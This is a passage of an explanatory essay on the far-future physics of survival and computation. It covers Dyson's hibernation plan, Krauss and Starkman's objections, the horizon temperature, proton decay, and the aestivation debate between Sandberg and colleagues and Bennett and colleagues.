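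## Whether a finite store can last forever

An agent isolated by cosmic expansion must live on what it already holds. Any finite store runs out if upkeep stays constant. If the agent can keep reducing its upkeep, however, the store might last forever, because infinitely many shrinking amounts can add up to a finite total. *Universe creation on a computer* explains how this could work for computation. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with the temperature, so a finite amount of energy can erase an unlimited number of bits in a universe that never stops cooling. For example, the agent could spend half its remaining energy each time the temperature halves. Each stage would use half as much energy as the one before, but erasing a bit would also take half as much, so every stage could erase the same number of bits.

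### Dyson's hibernation plan

Dyson worked out such a plan in 1979. He assumed that the universe expands forever without accelerating, that protons never decay, and that a mind depends on the structure of its body rather than the material. He concluded that if minds can exist only in flesh and blood, they need warmth and a steady supply of energy, which no galaxy can provide forever.

Dyson also assumed a "biological scaling hypothesis", under which an exact copy of a creature, with every energy halved and its surroundings at half the absolute temperature, would be alive and have the same experiences at half the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because energy sets the pace of change in its equations, but nobody can test it yet. The hypothesis compares creatures that are each built for their own temperature, so it doesn't apply to a single lizard cooling down, which slows much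 more sharply.

The rest of the argument takes six steps:

1. **Experience.** A creature at temperature T has experiences at a rate fT. Dyson set f so that a person at 300 kelvin has one "moment of consciousness" per second.
2. **Complexity.** Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q. A person gives off about 200 watts, which makes Q about 10^23 bits. For the whole human species, it is about 10^33.
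3. **Power.** A moment uses energy kQT, and moments arrive at the rate fT, so the creature needs a power of kfQT². Halving its temperature halves its rate of experience but cuts its power to a quarter.
4. **Waste heat.** The creature has to radiate this heat into space. Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons can emit at most a power proportional to NT³. This limit falls faster than the heat output, so below about (Q/N) × 10^−12 kelvin the creature cannot get rid of its heat. Its power then has a minimum, and its store runs out.
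5. **Hibernation.** To get around this, the creature stays awake for only a fraction g of the time, while its radiator works all the time. Its average power becomes kfQgT², and its average rate of experience becomes fgT.
6. **Schedule.** The creature lets both T and g fall in proportion to t^−α, where t is the age of the universe. Its experience is then the sum of t^−2α over all future time, which is infinite if α is below 1/2. Its energy use is the sum of t^−3α, which is finite if α is above 1/3.

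Dyson chose α = 3/8. The table applies his formulas to an agent that starts at 300 kelvin and 10^12 watts when the universe is 10^10 years old.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature (K) | Share of time awake | Average power (watts) | Experience since the start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 300 | All | 10^12 | 0 |
| 10^18 | 0.3 | 10^−3 | 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 10^34 | 3 × 10^−7 | 10^−9 | 10^−15 | 4 × 10^16 |
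| 10^98 | 3 × 10^−31 | 10^−33 | 10^−87 | 4 × 10^32 |

The total energy needed to live forever is eight times the starting power multiplied by the age of the universe at the start, or as much as 80 billion years at the original rate would use. For a society as complex as present-day humanity, Dyson calculated 6 × 10^30 joules, which he compared to what the Sun radiates in eight hours. At its present output, the Sun radiates that much in closer to four and a half hours. A rock about three and a half kilometres across would supply it if all the rock's mass were converted to energy. In Dyson's universe, then, even an agent that wants to live forever does not need to gather fuel on a cosmic scale.

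His calculation shows that the plan is consistent with the physics he assumed, but it does not show that anyone could build such a creature. He admitted he did not know what could replace nerves, muscles or a brain at such temperatures.

### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Krauss and Starkman accept the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument and still conclude that life cannot be eternal. They first rule out collecting fuel forever, arguing that a civilization could recover only a finite amount of energy even if dark energy faded and no galaxy were permanently out of reach. A machine that uses gravity to attract matter has a limited range, because at larger distances the expansion of the universe overcomes its pull. A black hole could absorb unlimited background radiation only if it started out some 10,000 times heavier than the visible universe. An agent that wants to live forever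 therefore has to make a finite store last.

They then raise several problems with hibernation. A sleeper needs an alarm clock, and the clock needs power. Dyson's heat limit applies to the clock as well, so it can't run at ever lower temperatures. The clock will also eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. Spare clocks would only postpone this, just as a fixed number of copies cannot protect the agent forever.

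Cooling also gets harder as the radiator gets colder, because it emits longer wavelengths. Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's formula fails once these wavelengths are much larger than the radiator. On the schedule in the table, they would exceed the width of a one-kilometre radiator after about 10^31 years. The agent could keep enlarging the radiator, but that creates other problems. Any receiver will also absorb only a finite number of photons from the cosmic background over all future time, so the agent eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues reply that the agent would keep thermal contact if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because space then retains a faint radiation of its own.

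Random quantum events are another danger. Contact with the surroundings suppresses them, but a hibernating mind has to be isolated. Dyson's answer, quoted in the Mail & Guardian, is that such fluctuations are unimportant for a mind made of dust grains that float freely and communicate through electric and magnetic fields.

Krauss and Starkman consider their last argument the most general. According to quantum mechanics, a finite object has a lowest energy level and a gap above it. Each time a computer erases information, it gives off heat and ends up in a lower state. To do this infinitely often, it would need infinitely many states, spaced ever more closely near the lowest level, and no finite object has them. Once the temperature is far below the gap, the computer can no longer absorb or emit energy, so it stops.

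Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that this holds only for digital minds, which store information in separate states within a fixed volume. His dust cloud has to expand as it cools. When it becomes 100 times as wide, each grain has 1,000 times as many quantum states, so the supply of states never runs out. He concluded that both sides were right, and that life can survive forever if it is analog but not if it is digital.

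This answers the objection about energy levels but does little about errors. A digital memory can correct small disturbances by restoring each bit to 0 or 1, as in the majority votes that protect copied files, but an analog memory has no fixed values to return to. Dyson's example of an analog memory, in his original paper, is the angle between two stars. Its capacity would grow with the logarithm of time, but only if the agent could measure the angle ever more precisely.

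### A lowest temperature

Accelerating expansion is a more serious problem for Dyson's plan. In a universe that accelerates at a constant rate, quantum theory predicts a faint thermal radiation associated with the horizon, similar to the Hawking radiation of a black hole. Its temperature is

T = ħH / 2πk

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, H is the expansion rate and k is Boltzmann's constant. Sandberg and colleagues give a value of 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvin. This matches today's expansion rate. The rate will fall by about a sixth before it settles, which would bring the temperature down to about 2.2 × 10^−30 kelvin.

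The cosmic background is far warmer now, but it cools by a factor of about 2.7 every 18 billion years. Cooling to the horizon temperature will take 69 such periods, or about 1.2 × 10^12 years. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 1.4 × 10^12. After that, waiting longer won't make the surroundings any colder. The agent could refrigerate itself, but a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. The agent can't use the horizon radiation as fuel either, because, according to Krauss and Starkman, cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it would take more free energy than the agent would get back.

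A lowest temperature sets a minimum energy for every erasure. At 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvin, this minimum is about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules per bit. The mass of the Earth, converted perfectly into energy, would allow about 2 × 10^94 erasures, and twice the mass would allow twice as many, but any finite store allows only a finite number. The agent that uses half its energy at each halving of the temperature gets only about a hundred halvings, starting from today's background temperature.

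Dyson's schedule runs into the same problem, but much later. By his formulas, the agent's temperature would take about 3 × 10^95 years to reach the lowest value. From then on, each moment of experience would use the same amount of energy, however long the agent slept in between. The energy that Dyson thought would last forever would run out after about 3 × 10^32 years of experience.

In practice, the agent would have to stop cooling before it reached the horizon temperature. At that temperature, the typical wavelength of thermal radiation is about six times the distance to the horizon, so no radiator could be large enough to emit it well. This is why a civilization the size of a supercluster would need 10^17 years to shed the entropy of a single bit. An agent that erases bits more often must run warmer and use more energy to erase each one.

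This limit also applies to Dyson's dust cloud. The cloud gains new states by expanding as it cools, so it stops gaining them when it stops cooling. Overbye (2002) reported in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* that even Dyson admitted the outcome was uncertain. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later work by Dyson for the conclusion that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman extend the result from life to technology in *Universal Limits on Computation*, arguing that acceleration limits the total information any civilization can ever store and process.

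### If dark energy is not constant

The lowest temperature exists because a constant dark energy keeps the expansion rate from falling to zero. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney examine what happens if dark energy thins out. If w has any constant value above −1, the expansion rate falls in proportion to 1/t, and the horizon temperature falls with it. The agent's temperature in Dyson's plan falls more slowly, as t^−3/8, so it always stays above that of the surroundings. The plan then works even though the expansion is accelerating and most galaxies are out of reach.

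Freese and Kinney show that a finite store can last forever only if the horizon temperature falls faster than t^−1/3. For a slowly changing field whose energy is proportional to φ^n, where φ is the strength of the field, they find that this condition holds only if n is below −2. If dark energy weakened for a while and then settled at a smaller constant value, the horizon temperature would still have a minimum, though a lower one. The present evidence that dark energy may be changing therefore does not settle whether a finite store could last forever.

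They also answer the argument from energy levels. The size of the horizon determines the lowest energy state available, so if the horizon keeps growing, lower states keep appearing and the agent never reaches a final one. They call this reasoning speculative and doubt whether such a system counts as finite. Even if it works, a finite agent can hold only a finite number of memories, so they conclude that life might be immortal but no individual could be. An agent that wants only to survive might disagree, since its goal doesn't require it to remember its whole past.

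In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik look for an endless supply of energy. If space expands slightly faster in some directions than in others, it stretches light by different amounts. Light arriving from different directions then has different temperatures, and an engine can run on the difference. They find that in universes with the right geometry and no dark energy, this engine could power an unlimited amount of information processing. This holds however small the difference in expansion rates is, and even if the engine's efficiency falls slowly towards zero.

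A constant dark energy smooths out these temperature differences exponentially fast and stops the engine. Barrow and Hervik expect a similar effect from dark energy that thins out while still causing acceleration, but they do not derive it. This seems to contradict Freese and Kinney. However, the engine is more vulnerable than Freese and Kinney's agent because it needs fresh temperature differences, while the agent uses energy it has already collected and only needs somewhere cold to put its heat.

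### Errors that the agent must erase

Reversible computers erase nothing, so they might avoid the minimum energy needed to erase data. Krauss and Starkman object that a mind with a finite memory has to clear space whenever it learns something or starts a new calculation. Without erasing, it could only shuffle the same data forever, which they do not consider life. An agent that wants only to survive might accept this, since it could repeat one long loop of thoughts and count every cycle as survival.

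But it would also have to correct the errors that heat and quantum tunnelling cause in the loop. For a bit held in place by an energy barrier of height E, Sandberg and colleagues give the approximate probability of each kind:

- **Heat.** The probability is proportional to e^(−E/kT). At the horizon temperature, a barrier of one electronvolt, about the energy scale of a chemical bond, makes this chance one in a number with some 2 × 10^33 digits.
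- **Quantum tunnelling.** The probability is about e^(−2r√(2mE)/ħ), where r is the size of the bit and m is the mass of the part that moves. Temperature doesn't appear in this formula, so cooling does not help.

For a memory the size of a supercluster, Sandberg and colleagues find that tunnelling becomes the main limit below about 10^−8 kelvin, which the background will reach in around 270 billion years. After that, the agent can reduce errors only by building larger or heavier bits. Doubling the size of a bit squares its probability of error, so a chance of one in a million becomes one in a trillion. But a finite amount of matter can only make bits of finite size, so their error rate never reaches zero.

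Each error therefore requires an erasure eventually, even if the agent uses spare bits to delay it. If dark energy stays constant, the agent's store is enough for a fixed number of these erasures. If errors occur at a steady average rate, however low, the agent's lifetime is that number divided by the rate.

The same is true of an agent that counts an inert record as itself. Dyson describes the end state in Krauss and Starkman's argument as a dead system, one that still holds information but can no longer process it. An agent that only needs its record to exist could regard that as survival, but a frozen system could not repair itself, so the record would last only until tunnelling scrambled too much of it.

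### How long matter lasts

Matter may wear out before the energy does. If protons decay, the agent loses its store and its body at the same rate. With a proton lifetime of 10^34 years, near the low end of what some theories predict, each kilogram of ordinary matter loses a proton or neutron about once every 17 million years. With a lifetime of 10^37 years, the representative value used in the timetable, it loses one about every 17 billion years. At first the agent can easily repair itself with atoms from its store, but the store is shrinking too.

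A larger store helps little against this. The amount of ordinary matter falls by a factor of about 2.7 in each proton lifetime, so the Sun's mass would take about 70 lifetimes to shrink to a kilogram. The mass of the whole Local Group, even if it were all ordinary matter, would take about 98. Gathering 2.3 trillion times as much matter would therefore let the agent last only about 40 per cent longer. It could keep energy in black holes, which may last far longer than protons, but to use that energy after the protons had decayed, it would need a body that wasn't made of them.

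If protons are stable, quantum tunnelling sets much later limits. Dyson estimates the time for an object to tunnel through a barrier as e^S multiplied by its natural period of vibration, where S grows with the height and width of the barrier and the mass of the object. For an iron atom moving past its neighbours in a solid, S is about 200, which gives his figure of 10^65 years for solid matter to flow. For two nuclei fusing into iron, S is about 3,500, so all ordinary matter turns into iron over some 10^1500 years.

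Iron can also tunnel into a black hole. The smallest mass a black hole can have determines how long that takes and which objects are safe from it. Dyson considers four possibilities for this minimum mass.

| Smallest possible black hole | Time for larger objects to collapse (years) | What lasts forever |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Comparatively short | Only radiation |
| 2 × 10^−8 kg (the Planck mass) | 10^(10^26) | Dust grains less than about 0.1 mm across |
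| 3 × 10^11 kg | 10^(10^32) | Any object lighter than this |
| About two solar masses | 10^(10^76) | Planets |

He considers the Planck mass most likely, because Hawking's theory implies that evaporating black holes shrink to about that size before they vanish. In that case, an agent that wanted a permanent body would have to live as a cloud of dust. Each grain would last forever but lose its pattern, because its atoms wander about, and after 10^1500 years it would be iron whatever it was before. The agent would have to keep rewriting its information, which takes energy.

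### What the agent should do

If dark energy is constant, no plan lets an agent last forever. An agent that values nothing but lasting forever can therefore base its choices only on the chance that this physics is wrong or incomplete. There is some room for doubt, since the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* notes that observations have not yet determined the properties of dark energy and dark matter, on which the fate of the universe depends.

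If dark energy thins out in the way Freese and Kinney require, matter is stable, and the engineering problems have solutions, Dyson's plan could work with a few kilometres of rock. The agent would want a reserve in case it had underestimated how much it needs, but a supercluster would add very little to its chances of survival. Starting to save energy early and avoiding accidents would help more.

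Other possibilities could require much more. Krauss and Starkman mention creating "baby universes" through wormholes, black holes or collisions between magnetic monopoles, particles nobody has found. Freese and Kinney add that future beings might make a universe in a laboratory and move into it. Nobody knows whether any of this is possible or how much energy it would take. An agent that wants only to last forever could therefore justify gathering a large store to prepare for unknown physics, provided that doing so did not put it at much risk before it had learned what it needed.

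An agent that values a longer life, even one that must end, has a more ordinary reason to gather resources. Krauss and Starkman expect the physical limits on a civilization to be more than 10^50 to 10^100 years away. If the energy for erasing errors runs out before protons decay, doubling the store doubles the agent's remaining lifetime. If proton decay is the earlier limit, doubling the store adds only about 0.7 of a proton lifetime, and the agent would gain more from learning to live without protons.

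## The case for waiting until the universe is colder

Even if no store lasts forever, its owner can choose when to use it. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should use almost nothing until the universe is far colder than it is now. They call this strategy aestivation, which means sleeping through a hot summer. Their article appeared in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society in 2016, a year before the preprint.

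### What a joule buys later

The argument has four steps:

1. Any civilization has to erase bits, if only to correct errors, and each erasure costs at least kT ln 2.
2. T is the temperature of the place where the waste heat goes. The coldest place that is available everywhere is the background of space, and it cools exponentially.
3. At 3 kelvin, one joule pays for up to 3.5 × 10^22 erasures. At the horizon temperature, where the cooling stops, it pays for 3.9 × 10^52.
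4. A civilization that waits can therefore get about 10^30 times as many erasures from the same store.

Sandberg was sent a similar summary by Bennett and colleagues and confirmed that it was fair. Bennett and colleagues dispute the conclusion because they think a civilization could put its entropy into matter it controls instead of into the background.

Almost all of the gain comes at the end of the wait. Halfway through the 1.2 trillion years of cooling, a joule can power 10^15 times as much computing as it can today, but only a million-billionth of what it will power at the end. A civilization that woke 41 billion years early would get a tenth of the full gain. If it used its stored energy evenly during the wait, it would do 63 per cent of its computing in the last 18 billion years, and its total would be about one sixty-ninth of what it could have done by sleeping until the end.

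If waiting were always better, the civilization would never use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The horizon temperature resolves the paradox because waiting brings no further benefit once the background stops cooling. They also consider a universe without horizon radiation, where the civilization should wait until its own heat matters as much as the heat around it, or until protons or black holes decay. If expansion were going to tear everything apart, the civilization should use its resources first.

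They also suggest stopping at 10^−8 kelvin, because memory errors at that temperature come mainly from tunnelling, so further cooling does little to reduce them. They expect the background to reach it around 270 billion years from now, which assumes faster cooling than their date for the lowest temperature. If the background cools by a factor of 2.7 every 18 billion years, reaching 10^−8 kelvin will take about 350 billion years. The reason for stopping there is also fairly weak, because each correction still takes less energy as the background cools. A civilization that stopped at 10^−8 kelvin would increase the computation it gets from its energy by a factor of only about 3 × 10^8.

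In a footnote, Sandberg and colleagues mention black holes as heat sinks that are already colder than the background. By Hawking's formula, a black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10^−17 kelvin. In principle, a civilization beside one could have a gain of more than 10^16 today. But a radiator at that temperature, with the same surface area as the hole, would give off only about 10^−46 watts. To get rid of heat faster, the civilization would have to run warmer, and the same problem limits what it can gain from a cold sky.

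### How the civilization's own heat shrinks the gain

A working computer is warmer than its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues treat the civilization as a black sphere of radius r that uses power P and radiates all of it away. Its temperature is then

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat, and T_dS is the horizon temperature. Their example has a radius of 50 megaparsecs, or about 160 million light years. If this civilization used one watt in total, less than a torch, its temperature would be 2.8 × 10^−11 kelvin. That is ten billion billion times the horizon temperature, so a single watt would reduce the gain from 10^30 to about 10^11.

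If the civilization uses its stored energy ten times faster, it erases 5.6 times as many bits each second, but the energy runs out ten times sooner, so it erases 44 per cent fewer bits in total. A civilization with no deadline should therefore use its energy as slowly as it can. One with a deadline should use its energy evenly over the time available. The total number of bits it can erase then grows with the fourth root of that time, so doing ten times as much computing takes ten thousand times as long.

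The main example in the aestivation paper is a civilization that uses up the ordinary matter of a supercluster in 10^33 years, before protons decay. The paper gives its power use as 5.7 × 10^21 watts, which implies a store of about 1.8 × 10^62 joules. At 3 kelvin, that would be enough to erase 6 × 10^84 bits. If the civilization spreads the energy over 10^33 years, it stays at 7.6 × 10^−6 kelvin and can erase about 2.5 × 10^90 bits, about 400,000 times as many.

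Sandberg and colleagues give a figure of 10^80 erasures for this case in both the preprint and the journal manuscript, but it doesn't follow from their own values for energy and temperature. If it were right, a civilization that waited would do less computing than one that spent everything today.

The table applies their formula to the same store used over different periods. The last two rows are their other examples, for which they give 10^93 and 10^115 erasures.

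| Time taken to spend the store (years) | Power (watts) | Temperature (K) | Erasures | Gain over 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 7.6 × 10^−6 | 2.5 × 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 10^37 | 5.7 × 10^17 | 7.6 × 10^−7 | 2.5 × 10^91 | 4 × 10^6 |
| 5.7 × 10^44 | 10^10 | About 10^−8 | 2 × 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| About 10^130 | 10^−75 | 5 × 10^−30 | 4 × 10^114 | 6 × 10^29 |

Only the last row comes close to the factor of 10^30, and it takes far longer than the largest black holes will last. Even the case at 10^−8 kelvin needs matter to survive for more than 10^44 years. If protons have a lifetime of 10^37 years, they will decay and release the store's energy at about the rate in the second row. Some of that energy would escape as neutrinos, but the rest would keep the civilization much warmer than 10^−8 kelvin.

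Other heat sources, which the formula leaves out, could also make the plan fail. A single star as bright as the Sun inside the sphere would warm it to about 10^−4 kelvin if the sphere absorbed all the light. The smallest stars will shine for about ten times as long as the background takes to reach its lowest temperature. Sandberg acknowledges in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Where are the aliens?* (2018) that stars and their warm remnants would lengthen the wait.

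The assumed radiator is also enormous. If the civilization spread its whole store over the sphere's surface, each square metre would contain less than a tenth of a gram. Gravity could not hold a typical structure of that size together. Busha and colleagues' formula implies that the heaviest clump in their simulation stays bound only out to about 10 megaparsecs. A radiator of that radius would run 2.2 times warmer at the same power, which cuts the gain in the main example to about 180,000.

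Bennett and colleagues also question whether ordinary thermodynamics still applies at such temperatures. As space expands, it contains fewer photons, so matter takes longer to reach the temperature of the background. There are limits to insulation and to the number of ways a bounded region can exchange radiation with its surroundings. They also note that nobody has shown the photon to be exactly massless. The experimental upper limit on its mass corresponds to a temperature of about 10^−14 kelvin. Below that temperature, a photon mass too small for experiments to have ruled out could change how the background behaves.

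Self-heating also makes a long sleep much less important. In the main example, the background becomes as cold as the civilization after about 230 billion years, and waiting much longer gains almost nothing. Sandberg and colleagues still advise against starting early, because energy used while the universe is warm supports exponentially less computation. But a civilization that spreads its store evenly over 10^33 years would use only about 2 × 10^−22 of it in the first 230 billion years, so it could start today and lose almost nothing. Most of its gain comes from using energy slowly, which it can do while awake.

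### Computing the most and lasting the longest

Sandberg and colleagues assume that information processing is a good measure of how much value a civilization can create. A civilization that values happiness needs energy to run happy minds, and one that values knowledge needs energy to produce and store it. Even if a civilization values actions for their own sake, any action that makes a difference changes some information. They admit that the argument would fail if energy could produce value without computation, because temperature would then not matter.

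A survival-only agent fits this assumption only in part. It has to correct errors, which takes less energy in the cold, but erasures are useful to it only for the repairs they make possible. It would therefore rather need fewer of them, whereas a civilization that maximizes computation prefers 10^90 erasures to 10^84.

If everything must end in 10^34 years, the maximizer should use all its stored energy by then, because any left over could have powered more computing. The survivor should use as little as possible at every moment, and it loses nothing if some energy is left at the end.

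Suppose the survivor must erase 3.5 × 10^22 bits a second, which takes one watt at 3 kelvin, and has a radiator the size of the Earth. As the background cools, the survivor cools too, because each erasure takes less energy and produces less heat. After about 130 billion years, its own heat keeps it from cooling below 0.0023 kelvin, where it needs only 0.00075 watts. If it converts matter to energy perfectly, the Earth's mass then lasts about 2 × 10^37 years, compared with 1.7 × 10^34 years at a constant one watt.

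A maximizer with the same planet and a deadline in 10^34 years would use 1.7 watts and consume the whole planet by then. The survivor would have used about three times the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. A deadline therefore reduces how much the survivor has to gather, but the maximizer can always use more.

The survivor also has little reason to sleep while the universe is warm. In this example, staying awake until the upkeep levels off uses about six kilograms of matter. Saved for later, that matter would have kept the agent alive for another 24 trillion years, which is only about a trillion-trillionth of its total lifetime. An agent might well accept that loss so that it can watch for threats during the warm era.

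An agent that wants only to survive gains much more by needing fewer repairs. If it halves its erasures, it produces less heat, so each remaining erasure also takes less energy. It then lasts about 2.5 times as long, a factor that holds until it gets close to the horizon temperature. This is a reason to build sturdier memory, or to keep most copies as inert records.

Slowing down thought also helps, but only up to a point. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future (with Anders Sandberg)* (2024), Sandberg explains that reversible computers have to run cold or slowly to work well, and that correcting errors will probably be their largest energy cost in the long run. Bennett and colleagues point out a second cost, similar to friction, that is inversely proportional to the time each step takes. If a step takes time τ and errors occur at a constant rate, the cost of one step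 is

a/τ + bτ

where a measures the friction and b the cost of errors per unit of time. A maximizer limited by its store should choose τ = √(a/b), at which the two costs are equal. If it runs faster, it wastes energy on friction, and if it runs slower, it spends too much on repairs between one step and the next.

The survivor cares about consumption per year rather than per step. Dividing the formula by τ gives a/τ² + b, which keeps falling as the agent slows down but never drops below b. At the maximizer's best speed, consumption per year is 2b. So a survivor that started at that speed and then stopped thinking altogether could only double its lifetime, assuming its error rate stayed the same.

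An agent that measures its survival by how much it experiences is closer to the maximizer. Wiblin and Harris give this as a reason to want more computation, since a mind that computes twice as much has lived twice as long by its own reckoning. But the same agent might not want to fill a supercluster with one mind. In Sandberg and colleagues' example, a message takes 326 million years to cross the sphere, so a mind that had to consult all its parts before each new thought would have only about 10^25 thoughts in 10^34 years. A civilization of many separate minds, each content with its own experiences, would not have this problem.

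### Whether to risk a long wait

For a maximizing civilization, each year of waiting increases what its stored resources can achieve by about one part in 18 billion. If the civilization discounts each calendar year more heavily than that, it should use the resources now.

A constant risk of losing the store has the same effect. If that risk is one in a billion per year, the civilization's chance of lasting 230 billion years is about one in 10^100, so small that a 400,000-fold gain doesn't make up for it. Even the one-in-a-million annual risk that Forethought cites for natural disasters on Earth is about 18,000 times too high for waiting to be worthwhile.

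Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to be safe and patient. They say such a civilization has mostly "seen it all", so it would miss little by sleeping, and it could leave a few explorers awake to report back at the end. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Sandberg says a young civilization has better things to do first, such as healing the sick and learning about the universe. He thinks waiting makes sense only after that, once exploring another hundred galaxies would bring few surprises.

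A civilization that discounts only experienced time would lose little by sleeping through the wait. But disaster could strike in any calendar year, so the limit of one in 18 billion would still apply. Its members would also have to agree on the plan, since some might want to wake early and use the stored resources.

A maximizer that expects to lose its stored energy has a reason to use it quickly, because the computing it has already done cannot be taken away. A survivor doesn't have this reason, because using energy faster doesn't let it live its future years early. It should use the energy to protect itself, or keep it.

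Hanson criticizes the aestivation hypothesis in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* (Overcoming Bias). He argues that even the savings from slow computing are a reason to start as soon as possible, because an early start leaves more time to spread the work over. He adds that a civilization would have to stay fairly active to watch for attacks and respond to them. Both points fit a civilization that wants only to survive, since it has to stay in existence throughout the wait anyway.

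### Staying at home with one planet

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the whole observable universe, used now at 3 kelvin, would allow about 2 × 10^92 erasures. The Earth's mass alone would allow about a hundred times as many if used at the horizon temperature. On this basis, they suggest in a footnote that stay-at-home civilizations with bounded goals might be common, because they could eventually get everything they want.

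The comparison leaves out the heat the civilization itself would produce. For the planet to match the universe, the civilization would have to stay below about 3 × 10^−28 kelvin. Even with a radiator 50 megaparsecs in radius, it would have to spread its energy use over 10^102 years. If it used the whole Earth to build that radiator, each square metre would have the mass of about 120 hydrogen atoms.

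With a radiator the size of the Earth and 10^34 years to use up the planet's mass, the computer would run at about 0.016 kelvin. The planet could then power about 4 × 10^66 bit erasures, about 190 times as many as at 3 kelvin. That gain is tiny compared with 10^30, but the planet could still support about 10^40 simulated lives of a century each, assuming Bostrom's 10^17 operations a second for a simulated brain and one bit erased per operation.

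The footnote's conclusion therefore still stands, although the comparison behind it is wrong. A civilization with a fixed target could probably meet it on one planet, and might not have to wait. At 3 kelvin, the Earth's mass would still supply enough energy for more than 10^37 of those lives.

A survival-only agent may have no such target and may simply want to last as long as possible. Whether a colder universe helps it do that at home depends on how much power it uses. The one-watt agent in the example benefits a great deal. An agent that uses 10^12 watts, with a radiator the size of the Earth, runs at about 14 kelvin. That is already warmer than today's background, so further cooling of the background would make almost no difference to it.

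This agent would benefit more from a larger radiator than from more fuel. Suppose its upkeep uses power only to erase bits, which would take 10^12 watts at 3 kelvin. To reduce that to 10^9 watts, the agent would have to run at 0.003 kelvin, which requires a radiator almost as wide as Neptune's orbit, far from any star. At one gram per square metre, the radiator would weigh about three times as much as the Moon. Once the background was cold enough, in something over 120 billion years, the agent's fuel would last a thousand times as long with this radiator. An agent with an Earth mass of fuel would have to collect another 999 Earth masses to last as long at 10^12 watts.

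## The objection that waiting gains nothing yet

A large radiator helps only an agent that radiates its waste heat into space. In *Foundations of Physics* (2019), Bennett and colleagues argue that nobody has to do this yet, because the universe is still full of matter that can absorb entropy. They see negentropy, rather than energy, as the scarce resource. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whatever the temperature of the sky, so a civilization loses nothing by being active now.

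### A model in which waiting pays

Sandberg and colleagues described their effect in words, so Bennett and colleagues built a model that reproduces it. The model has four parts:

1. A memory tape, which starts blank. The computer moves its errors onto the tape until the tape is full of random bits, and then it has to erase them before it can go on.
2. A work source, which can supply a large but finite amount of work. It has so few internal states that it can take in almost no entropy.
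3. An infinitely large heat bath, which cools on a fixed timetable and represents the cosmic background radiation.
4. An eraser, which uses work to pump entropy from the tape into the bath. It has too few internal states to keep any entropy itself.

All of the tape's entropy must go into the bath, because neither the eraser nor the work source can hold it. Erasing a full tape of N bits at temperature T therefore takes at least NkT ln 2 of work, the Landauer limit. Once the bath has cooled to half its temperature, the same work can erase twice as many bits, so the owner should wait.

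### The assumption that fails

The result depends on a work source that can do an enormous amount of work but cannot absorb entropy. Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias gives a raised weight, a charged battery and a tank of gas as examples of stores that a civilization might save for later. A raised weight comes close to the model's work source, but only if the owner ignores its metal, which could absorb heat. Bennett and colleagues trace the mistake to treating all of a store's energy as free energy.

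Most real matter is out of equilibrium, so it can absorb a great deal of entropy. A reservoir's maximum entropy depends on its energy, the kinds of particles in it, any other conserved quantities, and the largest volume it can fill without falling apart. Until the reservoir reaches that maximum, an ideal machine can erase the tape by moving entropy from it into the reservoir. The machine can erase one bit for each bit of negentropy in the reservoir, whatever the temperature of the sky.

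The two tanks of water in the earlier example, at 300 and 360 kelvin, allow about 3.6 × 10^24 erasures. Each erasure takes about a hundred times as much work as it would with a bath at 3 kelvin. But the work turns into heat that stays in the water, so that energy is still available.

Suppose the owner will one day have a heat bath at 3 kelvin. If it leaves the tanks alone until then, it can erase about 9.1 × 10^28 bits, treating the heat capacity of water as constant. If it uses the temperature difference between the tanks today, it can erase 3.6 × 10^24 bits now and exactly that many fewer later, so the total is the same.

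However, the early erasures are only about one part in 25,000 of the total, and the rest have to wait for the colder bath. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible might still do most of its computing late, but it has no reason to sleep until then.

Sandberg and colleagues mention that a civilization could erase information by using up something other than energy, such as an ordered collection of spins. They set this aside because making such a store would presumably take work, unless an unused one already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues' argument requires only ordinary hot and cold matter.

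Their argument also applies beyond computing. They give the example of a civilization that wants to arrange matter into works of art the size of galaxies and loses some energy to friction. The same reasoning applies to an agent that repairs its body, because any activity that uses up negentropy creates the same incentives.

### When everything has reached one temperature

The civilization will eventually use up all the differences within its store. The store will still contain heat, and an engine running between the store and the sky can do more work if the sky is colder.

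Bennett and colleagues consider a reservoir with temperature T_R and a constant heat capacity C, next to a bath at temperature T. When the reservoir gives up a little heat, a perfect engine turns the fraction 1 − T/T_R of it into work and passes the rest to the bath. Adding this up until the reservoir has cooled to T gives the total work:

W = C[T_R − T − T ln(T_R/T)]

Dividing by kT ln 2 gives the number of bits that this work can erase:

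N = (C/k ln 2)[T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

N is about 9.7 times C/k if the reservoir is ten times as hot as the bath, and about 136 times C/k if it is a hundred times as hot. When the ratio of the two temperatures is large, halving the bath's temperature roughly doubles the number of erasures, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

At this stage, waiting does let the owner erase more bits. Suppose the reservoir starts at 300 kelvin while the bath cools from 30 kelvin to 3. A patient owner waits for the bath to reach 3 kelvin and then erases 136 C/k bits. A greedy owner runs its engine at once, erases 9.7 C/k bits and is left with a reservoir at 30 kelvin. It can run the engine again as the bath cools further, but the more often it does so, the less it gains in total. In the table, the bath's temperature falls by the same factor before each later round.

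| Number of later rounds | Bits erased in later rounds (C/k) | Total with the first round (C/k) |
|---|---|---|
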